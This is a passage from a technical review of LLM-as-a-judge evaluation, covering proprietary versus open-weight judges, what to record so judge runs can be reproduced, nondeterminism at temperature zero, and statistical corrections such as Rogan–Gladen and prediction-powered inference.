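AlpacaEval's original method needs a judge that reveals its token probabilities, because it uses them to weight each preference. A builder who has to replace the judge with one that doesn't reveal them must also change the method.

Owners can also remove settings. L2-Bench runs its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature zero. The version of Anthropic's interface dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Older versions still accept the setting for Sonnet 4.6, but not for Claude 4.7 and later models, so a successor to this judge couldn't use the same configuration. Google began to phase out its temperature setting in July 2026. Researchers who run a model themselves can also fix the seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. JudgeArena does this, although calculations on graphics chips can still vary slightly. With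 a hosted judge, researchers can fix the seed only if the owner offers that setting.

Zhang and colleagues' third reason is that nobody outside the company can inspect a proprietary model's training data. In their study, a captioning metric called Pearl had been trained on a collection of human ratings that included 68.4% of the samples in another collection's test set, almost always with identical ratings. With those duplicates, Pearl would beat every ranked competitor in 99.8% of resampled versions of the test set. When the researchers removed the duplicates and retrained it, it came 12th. A second metric, DENEB, gained less than one point from duplicates, so the effect isn't always large. But the researchers could measure the effect only because they had the training data.

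Undisclosed training data is a weaker argument for open-weight judges, because downloading a model's parameters doesn't reveal what it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of their own open judges isn't documented image by image, but they consider it much less likely to include the human ratings than the images. The objection applies fully to any judge whose training data is unpublished, whether it is open-weight or proprietary.

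This study probably lost little accuracy by leaving out the proprietary judges. Earlier researchers had reported correlations for a GPT-4o judge close to the range of the open judges' correlations on the same test sets. But those figures come from a different implementation, and Zhang and colleagues say a repeatable comparison still needs to be done.

### Sending private questions to the owner

A hosted judge has to receive each answer it marks, usually with the question and the reference answer or rubric. This matters if the benchmark keeps some questions secret. If L2-Bench's official judge also marks answers to its secret questions, Anthropic, whose model leads the ranking, receives those questions and their reference answers. The benchmark's builder can sign a contract that forbids the judge's owner from training on this material, but usually cannot check that the owner complies.

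The internal company files in EnterpriseClawBench are hidden from other researchers, but the judge's owner receives all the material required to grade the answers. For medical records or unpublished research, this may be enough to rule out a hosted judge. Running a model on the benchmark builder's own computers avoids sending the data to the judge's owner.

### The case for a proprietary judge

Accuracy is the best argument for a proprietary judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges grade much less accurately on questions they can't answer themselves, especially without a reference answer. If the only model that can solve a set of expert problems is proprietary, it may also be the only adequate judge. Anyone could rerun an inaccurate open-weight judge, but they would reproduce its mistakes.

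But a builder has to demonstrate a proprietary judge's advantage on the validation set. On both L2-Bench and JailbreakBench, an open-weight candidate practically tied with the proprietary one. Chao and colleagues chose Llama as the judge for JailbreakBench, and it can still be run, while OpenAI has since shut down every version of GPT-4 that was available to them. Both benchmarks gave their judges clear criteria, and results may differ for tasks where the judge has to work out the solution itself.

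Proprietary judges are also convenient. A small university group can start using one within minutes, while running a large open-weight model requires expensive hardware and someone to maintain it. This advantage has shrunk because commercial services now host open-weight models too. Lushtaku and colleagues used one such service, OpenRouter, for most of their work. If it closes, they can run the same model weights elsewhere.

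Continuing to use a proprietary judge can also keep new results comparable with old ones. If 100 systems already have scores from one judge, switching to another makes all of those scores harder to use. This was a good reason to keep gpt-4-1106-preview for AlpacaEval until March 2026, when the model became unavailable. Before relying on comparability, a builder should check how long the judge will remain available. A year may be enough for a workshop competition with a fixed closing date, but is too short for a benchmark meant to track progress over several years.

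### What researchers ask for

In a 2023 commentary in *Nature Computational Science*, Palmer, Smith and Spirling argued that researchers who use a proprietary language model in academic work should explicitly justify why an open model wouldn't do. Their argument applies to any research use of a model, including as a judge.

This seems a reasonable standard for benchmarks, provided the justification includes a measurement. Stating that a judge was the strongest available model doesn't show how well it marks the kind of answer being tested. If a builder reports that the proprietary judge beat the best open-weight candidate by, say, six points on held-out answers, with a margin of error, readers can weigh that gain against the loss of reproducibility. If the candidates are tied, as on JailbreakBench, accuracy can't justify choosing the proprietary one.

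Formal rules have generally been less strict. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has allowed closed models under its paper checklist but asked that other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. Published verdicts could arguably satisfy this, even if nobody can run the judge again. Baltes and colleagues (2025) are more specific in their guidelines for software-engineering research, asking researchers to report the exact model version and configuration, share prompts and logs, and include an open model as a baseline.

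### The minimum to publish

A builder who uses a proprietary judge should choose a dated snapshot if the provider offers one, and report its full identifier. Anthropic's recent model names, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, contain no date, so the builder should copy them exactly and record the API version. An alias such as gemini-flash-latest is unsuitable for an official judge.

The paper should also give the dates on which the judge marked each system's answers. Verdicts from October 7 and October 9, 2026 are both labelled "gemini-3.7-flash" but come from two different models. A reader who has the dates can check them against the owner's announcements and find which runs came before the change. Otherwise, the only sign of it might be an unexplained jump in the scores.

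The builder should also publish all the raw outputs, including the evaluated systems' complete answers, the exact prompts, the judge's full responses and any token probabilities the service returned. Failed requests and refusals belong in the same file, because removing them can change the average. A table of final scores isn't enough even to recompute the results, since it doesn't show how the builder combined the verdicts or handled missing ones.

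Finally, an open-weight judge should score the same answers, and the builder should publish its scores next to the official ones. Other researchers can then use the open-weight judge to score new systems on the same scale after the proprietary judge has shut down. Comparing the two sets of scores also shows which parts of the ranking depend on the choice of judge. Lushtaku and colleagues paid about 25 cents per 1,000 comparisons with the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, though long answers and detailed rubrics cost more. The builder can add these scores even after the proprietary judge has shut down, but only if it still has the evaluated systems' answers.

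## What an open-weight judge preserves and what it still needs

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight judge can keep running it, whatever its developer later does with the model. This helps a benchmark only if the judge marks well and other people can run it in the same way. There is now fairly good evidence that open-weight judges can mark well, at least when they have a reference answer or a rubric. Other people need more than the model file to run a judge in exactly the same way.

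### How open-weight judges compare with proprietary ones

The broadest comparison is *Judge's Verdict* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA. They had 43 open-weight and 11 proprietary judges mark 1,994 answers, mostly to questions about documents, with the correct answer in the prompt. Three people had already marked each answer as wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. The best open-weight judge, Mixtral-8x22B, reached 0.813, and the best proprietary one, GPT-4.5, reached 0.806.

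Mixtral's lead over GPT-4.5 is too small to mean much, and Mixtral had also written some of the answers it marked. But two other open-weight judges, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 70B, also scored slightly above GPT-4.5. Human-level agreement was reached by 22 of the 43 open-weight judges and 5 of the 11 proprietary ones. The comparison with people is fair because the researchers compared each judge with one person at a time. Scores varied much more within each group than between the two groups' best judges. The proprietary judges ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, and the open-weight ones from almost zero, for a tiny Llama model, to 0.81.

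These models are all from 2025 or earlier. In *ELBench*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges for a benchmark of language models as teachers and tutors. Three experts and five candidate judges scored the same 300 open-ended answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 agreed best with the experts on all three kinds of task, with an average kappa of 0.83. Kimi-2.6 came second with 0.80, and Llama-4 came last with 0.75. Kappa between pairs of experts was 0.856. All these figures use the version of kappa that penalizes near misses only lightly.

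The gap between Qwen3.6 and the experts is probably larger than it looks. Jiang and colleagues compared the judge with a pooled label, the experts' median score after they had discussed their disagreements, but compared the experts only with one another. A pooled label is easier to agree with. The candidate judges also included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This helps keep the judge independent, since all three companies have a model on the leaderboard, but the result can't show how Qwen3.6 compares with their models as a judge.

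*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a comparison. It tests how well AI agents remember the details of long tasks, and uses the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to check each answer against a reference. On 300 answers that people had also marked, the model passed 190 of the 205 correct ones and failed 88 of the 95 incorrect ones. It agreed with the human marks 92.7% of the time (95% interval about 89% to 95%), and its J was 0.85.

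Zhao and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on these answers, and it gave the same verdict as Qwen3-32B on 92.8% of them. The two judges could still differ widely in how often they agree with the human labels. On each of the remaining 7.2% of answers, exactly one judge matches the human label. GPT-5.4's agreement with the labels could therefore be anywhere from about 85%, if Qwen is always the one that matches, to nearly 100%, if GPT-5.4 always is. The paper doesn't report GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels, so whether the two judges are equally good remains unknown.

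Lushtaku and colleagues compared both kinds of judge with human voters. They took 100 English prompts for each of 20 popular models from Chatbot Arena and had each judge choose between the same answers that users had voted on.

| Judge | Type | Kappa with human votes (95% interval) | Cost per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 0.17 (0.14–0.20) | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Proprietary | 0.17 (0.13–0.20) | $0.47 |
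| Qwen3.5 122B | Open-weight | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) | $4.16 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Open-weight | 0.14 (0.11–0.17) | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Open-weight | 0.12 (0.09–0.15) | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Proprietary | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | $0.36 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | Open-weight | 0.08 (0.05–0.11) | $0.74 |

All of these kappas are low. If each answer in a pair won half the time and there were no ties, a kappa of 0.17 would mean 58.5% agreement, compared with 50% from tossing a coin. But the task is hard for people too. When the researchers relabelled 200 items themselves, in English and French, their kappa was about 0.2. The best judges in their table fall slightly short of this figure, although the researchers write that the judges outperform it.

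Gemma therefore did as well as Gemini at about half the price. The prompt is unlikely to explain this. Lushtaku and colleagues tuned their prompt with open-weight judges in mind, but Gemini did no better with Arena-Hard's own prompt (0.16), and GPT-5.4 nano did no better with AlpacaEval's (0.11). The main limitation is that both proprietary judges are small, cheap models. A good open-weight judge can match those, but the result doesn't show how it compares with the largest proprietary models. Skywork-Critic came last, so special training as a judge doesn't guarantee better agreement.

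The researchers then calculated Elo ratings, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank models, from Gemma's verdicts instead of the human votes. The new ratings differed from the human ones by 54 points on average. When two models are 54 points apart, the stronger one should win about 58% of the time. Errors of this size can easily change the order of closely rated models, but a clearly weaker model would still rank low.

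Agreement also depends on the language. In tests of three open-weight judges on other languages, Gemma beat Qwen3.5 27B in most. But in three languages, the interval for kappa included zero, so the judges may have done no better than chance. Lushtaku and colleagues exclude those languages by default.

### Where a proprietary judge may still win

None of these comparisons shows a clear win for proprietary judges, but none tests the conditions where one is most likely. Given the results of Krumdick and colleagues, the strongest proprietary models should have their largest advantage on very hard questions with no reference answer. The judges in *Judge's Verdict* and AMA-Bench had references, and Chatbot Arena's votes record which answer users preferred, which is often a weak indication of whether the answer was correct.

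A benchmark builder with hard questions and no references should therefore include a top proprietary model among the candidates, at least to measure how much accuracy an open-weight judge would lose. Choosing an open-weight judge by reputation is also risky. In *Judge's Verdict*, GPT-4.5 agreed with people better than 40 of the 43 open-weight judges did.

### What to fix besides the weights

The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. Two people can download the same weights and still get different verdicts, because the verdicts also depend on the input format, the software and the hardware. The builder has to fix and record all of these.

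| What to fix | What to record | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | A hash of each file | The developer uploads a corrected version under the same name |
| Numerical precision | The number format and any compression method | A compressed copy gives different verdicts |
| Chat template | The template file | The model gets its instructions in an unfamiliar format |
| Judge prompt | The full text and a hash | A small edit changes the marking rules |
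| Input handling | Length limits and any text that the program removes | The judge never sees the end of a long answer |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | Verdicts vary at random |
| Reasoning budget | The maximum length of the judge's reasoning | The judge runs out of space before it gives a verdict |
| Reading the output | The code that extracts the verdict and the rule for failures | Missing verdicts change the average |
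| Inference software | Name, version and all options | An update changes a default |
| Hardware | Type and number of graphics chips | Rounding differences change close verdicts |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the code, so two people can compare hashes to check that they have the same model. A model's name is often too vague for this. *ELBench* calls its judge "Qwen3.6" in the text, which is the name of a family of models. Only the web address in the reference list points to a particular model, which has 35 billion parameters.

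The chat template is a small piece of code that adds markers for where the instructions end and the model's reply begins. It usually comes in a separate file from the weights, and a developer can correct it after release without changing a hash of the weights alone.

Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Many people reduce it from 16 bits to 8 or 4 so that a large model fits on a cheaper machine. Ye and colleagues studied compression because it can damage a model's answers, and it can damage a judge's verdicts in the same way. A builder who validates the 16-bit version but runs a 4-bit version has not validated the judge they are using.

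JudgeArena records most of this automatically. Each run saves the exact command, software versions, hashes of the judge's prompts and every setting, including defaults. According to its documentation, this is enough to fully reconstruct an evaluation. But the fields it describes don't include a hash of the model files or the type of graphics chip, so a builder should add both.

The program's smaller settings also affect results, as its logs show. In a set of 33,656 comparisons, the program shortened an answer before passing it to the judge in only 164 cases (0.5%), but 67 of those involved a single model, SmolLM3-3B. In a sample log of 30 comparisons, one system had 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 comparisons with no usable verdict. The program left out the last 2, which gave a win rate of 14.3%. Counting them as losses would have given 13.3%, and counting them as wins 20%.

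Some changes make little difference. When Lushtaku and colleagues translated the judge's prompt into Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese to match the language of the questions, none of the 32 win rates moved by more than about two percentage points. But a builder can't know in advance which settings will matter, and recording them all takes almost no effort.

### Why a verdict can change at temperature zero

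A language model judge often gives different verdicts on the same input, even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks the highest-scoring option for each word or fragment of a word. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge of translated database code changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at this setting.

One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and when it adds another 0.4 it gets 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers usually keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale.

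A language model calculates each score by adding up many numbers. A graphics chip speeds this up by splitting a long sum into parts, adding them up at the same time and combining the results. The server also handles several requests together in a batch, and the software may split the sums differently for a batch of 3 than for a batch of 30. The scores for an answer can therefore change slightly depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

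A tiny change in the scores doesn't matter when "pass" scores much higher than "fail", but it can change the verdict when the two are almost tied. A judge that writes out its reasoning first has many more points where this can happen. If two words are nearly tied early in the explanation, choosing the other one can lead to a different argument and a different verdict.

On a hosted service, batch size depends on other customers' requests. It can also vary on the builder's own machine if the program sends many answers at once and the requests finish at different times.

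Rounding is unlikely to be the only reason for a rate as high as 16.2%, since a hosted model can also change between two runs. Other judges may be much more stable, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in the L2-Bench test. A builder should therefore measure the rate for their own judge by having it mark the same few hundred answers twice.

The variation affects the pass rate less when a benchmark has more answers. Suppose two runs of a pass-or-fail judge differ on 16.2% of verdicts, and the changes are independent and equally likely in both directions. The two pass rates would typically differ by about one percentage point on a benchmark with 1,000 answers, and by about three percentage points on one with 100.

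Developers can remove the effect of the batch by rewriting the calculations so that the chip always adds the numbers for a request in the same order, however many other requests it is handling. The inference program vLLM, which JudgeArena can use, offers such a mode for some models and chips. The same input then gives exactly the same output as long as the software and hardware stay the same, but a different type of chip may still round differently.

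This makes the judge slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to split the work for each batch. The slowdown depends on the model and the chip, so a builder should time a small sample in both modes. Sending one answer at a time also keeps the batch the same, but it leaves most of the chip idle and is usually much slower. For a benchmark that marks each answer once, a slower judge is often acceptable. A builder who needs the faster mode can instead measure and publish how often verdicts change.

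### The same weights at different hosts

Many builders use an open-weight judge through a hosting company because they don't have the hardware to run it. The host then chooses many of the settings in the table above. Two hosts can correctly list a model under the same name even if one runs it at 16-bit precision and the other at 8-bit. They may also use different versions of the chat template, different limits on output length or different software.

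A service such as OpenRouter adds another complication because it may send requests from a single run to different hosts. The builder should choose one host, turn off automatic switching, and record the host's name and stated precision. Grynets and colleagues also save the model name returned with each response alongside the name they requested, so they may be able to detect when the service has used a different model.

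If a host closes, the builder can run the judge elsewhere, but has to check that it still behaves the same way. This is much easier if the builder prepares while the host is still available, by running the judge on a few hundred answers twice there and once on another machine. Suppose the host's two runs differ on 2% of verdicts. If the new machine also differs from the host on about 2%, it is probably running the same judge. If it differs on 8%, some setting has changed, and the builder can look for it while the host is still available to compare against. A builder who never measured the host's own variation can't tell later whether 8% is normal.

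### Licences, memory and running costs

A judge's licence determines who may use it and whether the benchmark's builder may share a copy. Gemma 4 31B's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone, including companies, use, change and redistribute the model. The builder can therefore store the model files with the benchmark, so that the judge remains available even if the developer stops hosting it. Other open-weight models have stricter terms. The licence for Tiny-Aya-Global, which Lushtaku and colleagues evaluated, forbids commercial use. If a judge had the same licence, many companies couldn't run the benchmark on their own products.

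The main practical obstacle is memory. A model needs about two gigabytes per billion parameters at 16-bit precision, one at 8-bit and half a gigabyte at 4-bit, plus some space for the text it is reading. Gemma 4 31B therefore needs about 62 gigabytes at 16-bit, which would not fit on a single 48-gigabyte L40 graphics card. Lushtaku and colleagues ran the models they were evaluating on that card and used a host for the judge. An 8-bit version of Gemma would fit on an L40, but the builder would have to validate it separately.

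Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which reduces computation. Qwen3.5 122B uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion. But the machine running it still has to hold all of them in memory, which takes about 244 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so most people who want to run this judge themselves can't.

Running costs vary more between models than between the open-weight and proprietary groups. Qwen3.5 27B agreed with people no better than the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B but cost 16 times as much per comparison, perhaps partly because it writes more text before it answers. Choosing Gemma over Gemini 3.1 Flash saves only $2.20 per 10,000 comparisons, which is a weak reason to choose a judge for a benchmark of ordinary size. Price matters more when the judge has to read long documents or when the alternative is a top proprietary model.

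### What repeated runs can and can't fix

A builder can reduce random variation by running the judge several times on each answer and taking the majority verdict. Jiang and colleagues do this with nine runs per answer. If a judge gives the correct verdict on an answer 80% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is correct about 90% of the time, and the majority of nine about 98%.

By the same calculation, majority voting makes the result worse when the judge is usually wrong. If the judge gives the correct verdict only 20% of the time, for example because it favors a confident style, the majority of nine verdicts is correct only 2% of the time. Repetition moves the result toward the judge's most frequent verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. It also multiplies the cost by nine, and it does almost nothing if the judge already gives the same verdict every time.

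Repeated runs also help show whether a difference between two systems is real. Grynets and colleagues run each system several times, subtract its lowest result from its highest, and report a difference between two systems only if it is larger than the sum of their ranges. They discarded an apparent improvement of 18.7 percentage points because the repeated runs varied by 20.3. The rule prevents many false claims, but it also misses real differences. In their simulations with five runs per system, a difference had to be almost six times the standard deviation of a single run to have an 80% chance of passing. More runs make the rule stricter, because the range tends to grow with every run. An ordinary margin of error shrinks as runs are added, so it is the better choice once there are enough runs.

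Neither method can show that a judge is accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested this with two small open-weight judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, run on a local computer. GPT-2, a very small language model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times with the same rubric.

Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen on 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.28 and 0.34. The average correlation between two human raters was 0.97, so disagreement among them can't explain this. Llama was more consistent than Qwen but agreed less with people. The gap was wider on mathematics, where Llama's correlation with people was 0.03 and Qwen's was 0.51, although each of these figures comes from only 60 answers.

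Both judges are old and small, and GPT-2's answers are much weaker than those on a modern leaderboard, so the correlations are weak evidence about a judge like Gemma 4 31B. Compression may also have affected the results, because the judges ran in Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers that usually downloads compressed versions by default. But a judge of any age can be consistent and still inaccurate. Llama consistently scored answers far too high, and more runs would not have corrected that.

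## Reporting scores that include the judge's errors

A benchmark can be accurate even if its judge consistently scores answers too high, because a builder who has measured the judge's error rates can use them to correct its pass rate. Many builders report how often the judge agrees with people but publish its pass rate uncorrected.

A judge that agrees closely with human labels can still produce misleading scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that in the worst case, a judge with 90% agreement can put a system's score 10 points too high or too low. In Arawjo's simulations of less extreme conditions, a biased pass-or-fail judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a statistically significant difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

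### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The judged rate equals J times the true rate, plus the false-positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges and adds a margin of error.

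JailbreakBench's judge, Llama-3-70B, had a sensitivity of 94.5% (104 of 110 positives), a specificity of 88.4% (168 of 190 negatives) and a J of 0.83. If it calls 50% of 1,000 answers from a new system positive, the corrected rate is (0.500 + 0.884 − 1) / 0.830, or about 46%. The correction lowers the score because the judge would make about 62 false positives and 25 misses. The two kinds of error would cancel out at a true rate of 68%, and above that the raw score would be too low.

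If the judge calls only 15% of the answers positive, the corrected rate is about 4%. Of the 150 positive verdicts, about 111 would be wrong. A judged rate below 11.6%, the judge's false-positive rate, would give a negative corrected rate, which Lee and colleagues replace with zero.

### Where the margin of error comes from

The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge has marked a limited number of answers and because people have labelled a limited number. Lee and colleagues combine these in one formula:

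variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the judged rate, n is the number of answers the judge marked, and θ is the corrected rate. The builder measured specificity, q₀, on m₀ negatives and sensitivity, q₁, on m₁ positives.

The p(1 − p)/n term covers random variation in the system's answers, and it shrinks as the judge marks more of them. The term with q₀ covers uncertainty about specificity and matters most when nearly all the answers are negative, because the judge then has many chances to make a false positive. The term with q₁ covers uncertainty about sensitivity and matters most when positives are common. Dividing by J² accounts for how much the correction stretches the scale. When J is 0.5, the correction doubles every error, which quadruples the variance.

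The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For the two cases above, the formula gives:

| | Judged rate 50% | Judged rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected rate | 46.3% | 4.1% |
| Share of variance from the 1,000 answers | 49% | 20% |
| Share from uncertain specificity | 31% | 79% |
| Share from uncertain sensitivity | 20% | under 1% |
| Margin of error | ±5.3 points | ±5.9 points |

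The first system's true rate is probably between 41% and 52%. The second system's interval runs from zero to 10%, so it may produce harmful content in one answer out of ten or almost never. The builder needs more human labels on negatives, because having the judge mark a million answers would only reduce the margin from 5.9 to 5.3 points.

For small validation sets, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval, which adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labels. In these two cases the adjustment moves the ends of the interval by half a point at most. They tested the adjusted interval in 10,000 simulated runs, using a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, 200 human labels and 1,000 judged answers. It contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at the few true rates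 where the judge's errors cancel out.

### Whether to use the judge at all

Instead of labelling those 300 answers, the experts could have labelled 300 from the new system, and the builder could have estimated its rate without the judge. The margin would then be ±5.6 points at a true rate of 46% and ±2.3 points at 4%. So using the judge barely helps in the first case and makes the estimate much worse in the second.

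Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than a score from the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and even then the judge only helps when the true rate is near 50%. They checked seven judges against this threshold using Chatbot Arena votes, and none met it, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge.

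The correction's main advantage is that the builder can reuse the labels. Once people have labelled 300 answers, the builder can use the judge's error rates on those answers to correct the scores of the next fifty systems without more human labelling, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on every system's answers.

### When the error rates don't carry over

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good answers in the validation set differs from the new system's, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This is a strong assumption, because one system's mistakes may be harder to spot than another's.

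Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions whose answer key shows which answers are right. The evaluated systems were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, read each system's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judge's error rates and the rest to score the systems. On the 717 biology questions, the results were:

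| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Raw judged rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

(The corrected figures are medians over resampled data, so the columns don't subtract exactly.)

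Gemma 3 was the better system, but the judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both systems' scores with one shared set of error rates made the error larger, because this correction divides the judged gap by J, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. The 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so a reader would have concluded with great confidence that the worse system was far ahead. Using separate error rates for each system removed that false confidence, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8, which is too wide to show which system was better.

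The judge marked about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers as incorrect, but only 1% of Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the cause probably lies in how Gemma 3 writes its reasoning. A benchmark builder who had labelled only Qwen's answers would not have discovered the high error rate on Gemma 3's.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and checking whether the difference could be zero. On biology, the interval for the difference runs from −0.46 to −0.13, which clearly excludes zero. On mathematics, the interval includes zero. The two systems were almost tied on mathematics, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points (interval −15.6 to −3.0). A difference in J too small for the check to detect can still reverse a close comparison.

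These conditions were difficult for the judge, which had no reference answer. Its J was at most 0.52 in either subject, compared with 0.83 for the judge in the worked example. A high J limits the error in the corrected rate but doesn't remove it. If Llama-3-70B's specificity were five points lower on the new system than on the validation set, the corrected rate of 46% would be about three points too high. Detecting such a change takes many labels. With 150 labels on each of two systems, in the same mix as the JailbreakBench set, the difference in J would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

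### Prediction-powered inference

The alternative is to have people label some answers from every system. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses those labels to estimate the error in the judge's average score for each system, then subtracts it.

Suppose a judge passes 50% of a system's 1,000 answers. People label a random 100 of them and pass 47, while the judge passes 52 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on the labelled answers is five points too high, so the method subtracts five points from 50% and reports 45%.

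A refined version, called PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

With λ = 1, this is the calculation above: 47 + (50 − 52) = 45. The method picks the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For a judge as good as the one in the worked example, λ would be about 0.8 at this pass rate, giving an estimate of 45.4%. For a useless judge, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human rate of 47%. The formula doesn't divide by J, so a bad judge wastes money but doesn't make the estimate unstable.

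How much a judge helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels/answers))

With the error rates from the worked example, ρ² is 0.68 at a true rate of 46% and 0.21 at 4%. So 100 labels on 1,000 answers are worth about 260 in the first case and 124 in the second. The same judge is far less useful when positives are rare. This gives a rough comparison of the two methods for a benchmark with ten systems and 1,000 answers from each:

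| Method | Human labels in total | Margin at a true rate of 46% | Margin at a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 300 shared labels | 300 | ±5.3 | ±5.9 |
| 100 labels per system, no judge | 1,000 | ±9.8 | ±3.9 |
| PPI++, 100 labels per system | 1,000 | ±6.1 | ±3.5 |
| PPI++, 300 labels per system | 3,000 | ±4.1 | ±2.1 |

The shared correction seems to be good value for scores in the middle of the scale, but its margin doesn't include the risk that the judge's error rates differ between systems. PPI++ avoids that risk, but its labeling cost rises with every system the builder adds. The PPI++ margins for a score of 4% are only approximate, because 100 labels would include about four positives.

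PPI++ can also fail. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, when the true gap was 4.8. Its interval, 5.9 to 23.7, excludes the true gap. Because J is so low, the method relies heavily on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma 3 seems to have done unusually well. The estimate using the second judge was similar, but it relied on the same labelled questions, so it adds little confirmation. On mathematics, PPI++ estimated a gap of −0.9 points, and its interval contained the true gap.

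The labelled answers must also be a random sample of the system's own answers. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and 50% of a system's answers are good. If the builder reuses labels from an older system with only 25% good answers, basic prediction-powered inference gives 40% on average, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 50%. Lee and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen. That makes sense when the builder can't label the new system's answers, but labelling a fresh random sample of them avoids the problem.

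With very few labels, the judge may match all of them by chance. The method then treats the judge as perfect and reports too small a margin of error. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing this.

For graded scores, prediction-powered inference works the same way, with averages in place of pass rates. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires estimating how often the judge gives each grade for each true grade. On a six-point scale that means 30 separate rates, so Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades.

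### How many labels to budget for

Without a judge, estimating a true rate of 46% with a confidence interval 10 points wide takes about 380 human labels. If the judge from the worked example marks 1,000 answers, PPI++ can reach the same width with human labels for about 160 of them.

Having the judge mark more answers soon stops helping. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Jane Paik Kim, 2026) shows that the number of human labels can't fall below n × (1 − ρ²), where n is the number needed without a judge. For the example above, that minimum is about 120. In one of Kim's cases, a study needs 200 human labels without a judge, and ρ² is 0.7. It still needs 100 with 400 judge verdicts and 65 with 2,000, and no number of verdicts can bring it below 60.

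Builders can save a little more by labelling more answers where the judge is less reliable. If ρ² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 for the other half, builders following Kim's best plan would label 33 answers from the first half and 61 from the second. But compared with spreading the labels evenly, the saving was at most about 13% in the cases Kim tried, and around 2% when the halves were more alike.

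Lee and colleagues give an example of the Rogan–Gladen correction in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it passes 30% of an unlimited number of answers. Two hundred labels isn't a good general rule, because the corrected rate in this example is zero and the formula cuts off the half of the interval below zero. Even with that cutoff, their formula seems to require about 180 labels of each kind, or 360 in total. If the same judge passed 50% of the answers, the builder would need about 880 labels, more than twice as many as without a judge. With the better judge from the worked example, about 180 would be enough at that pass rate.

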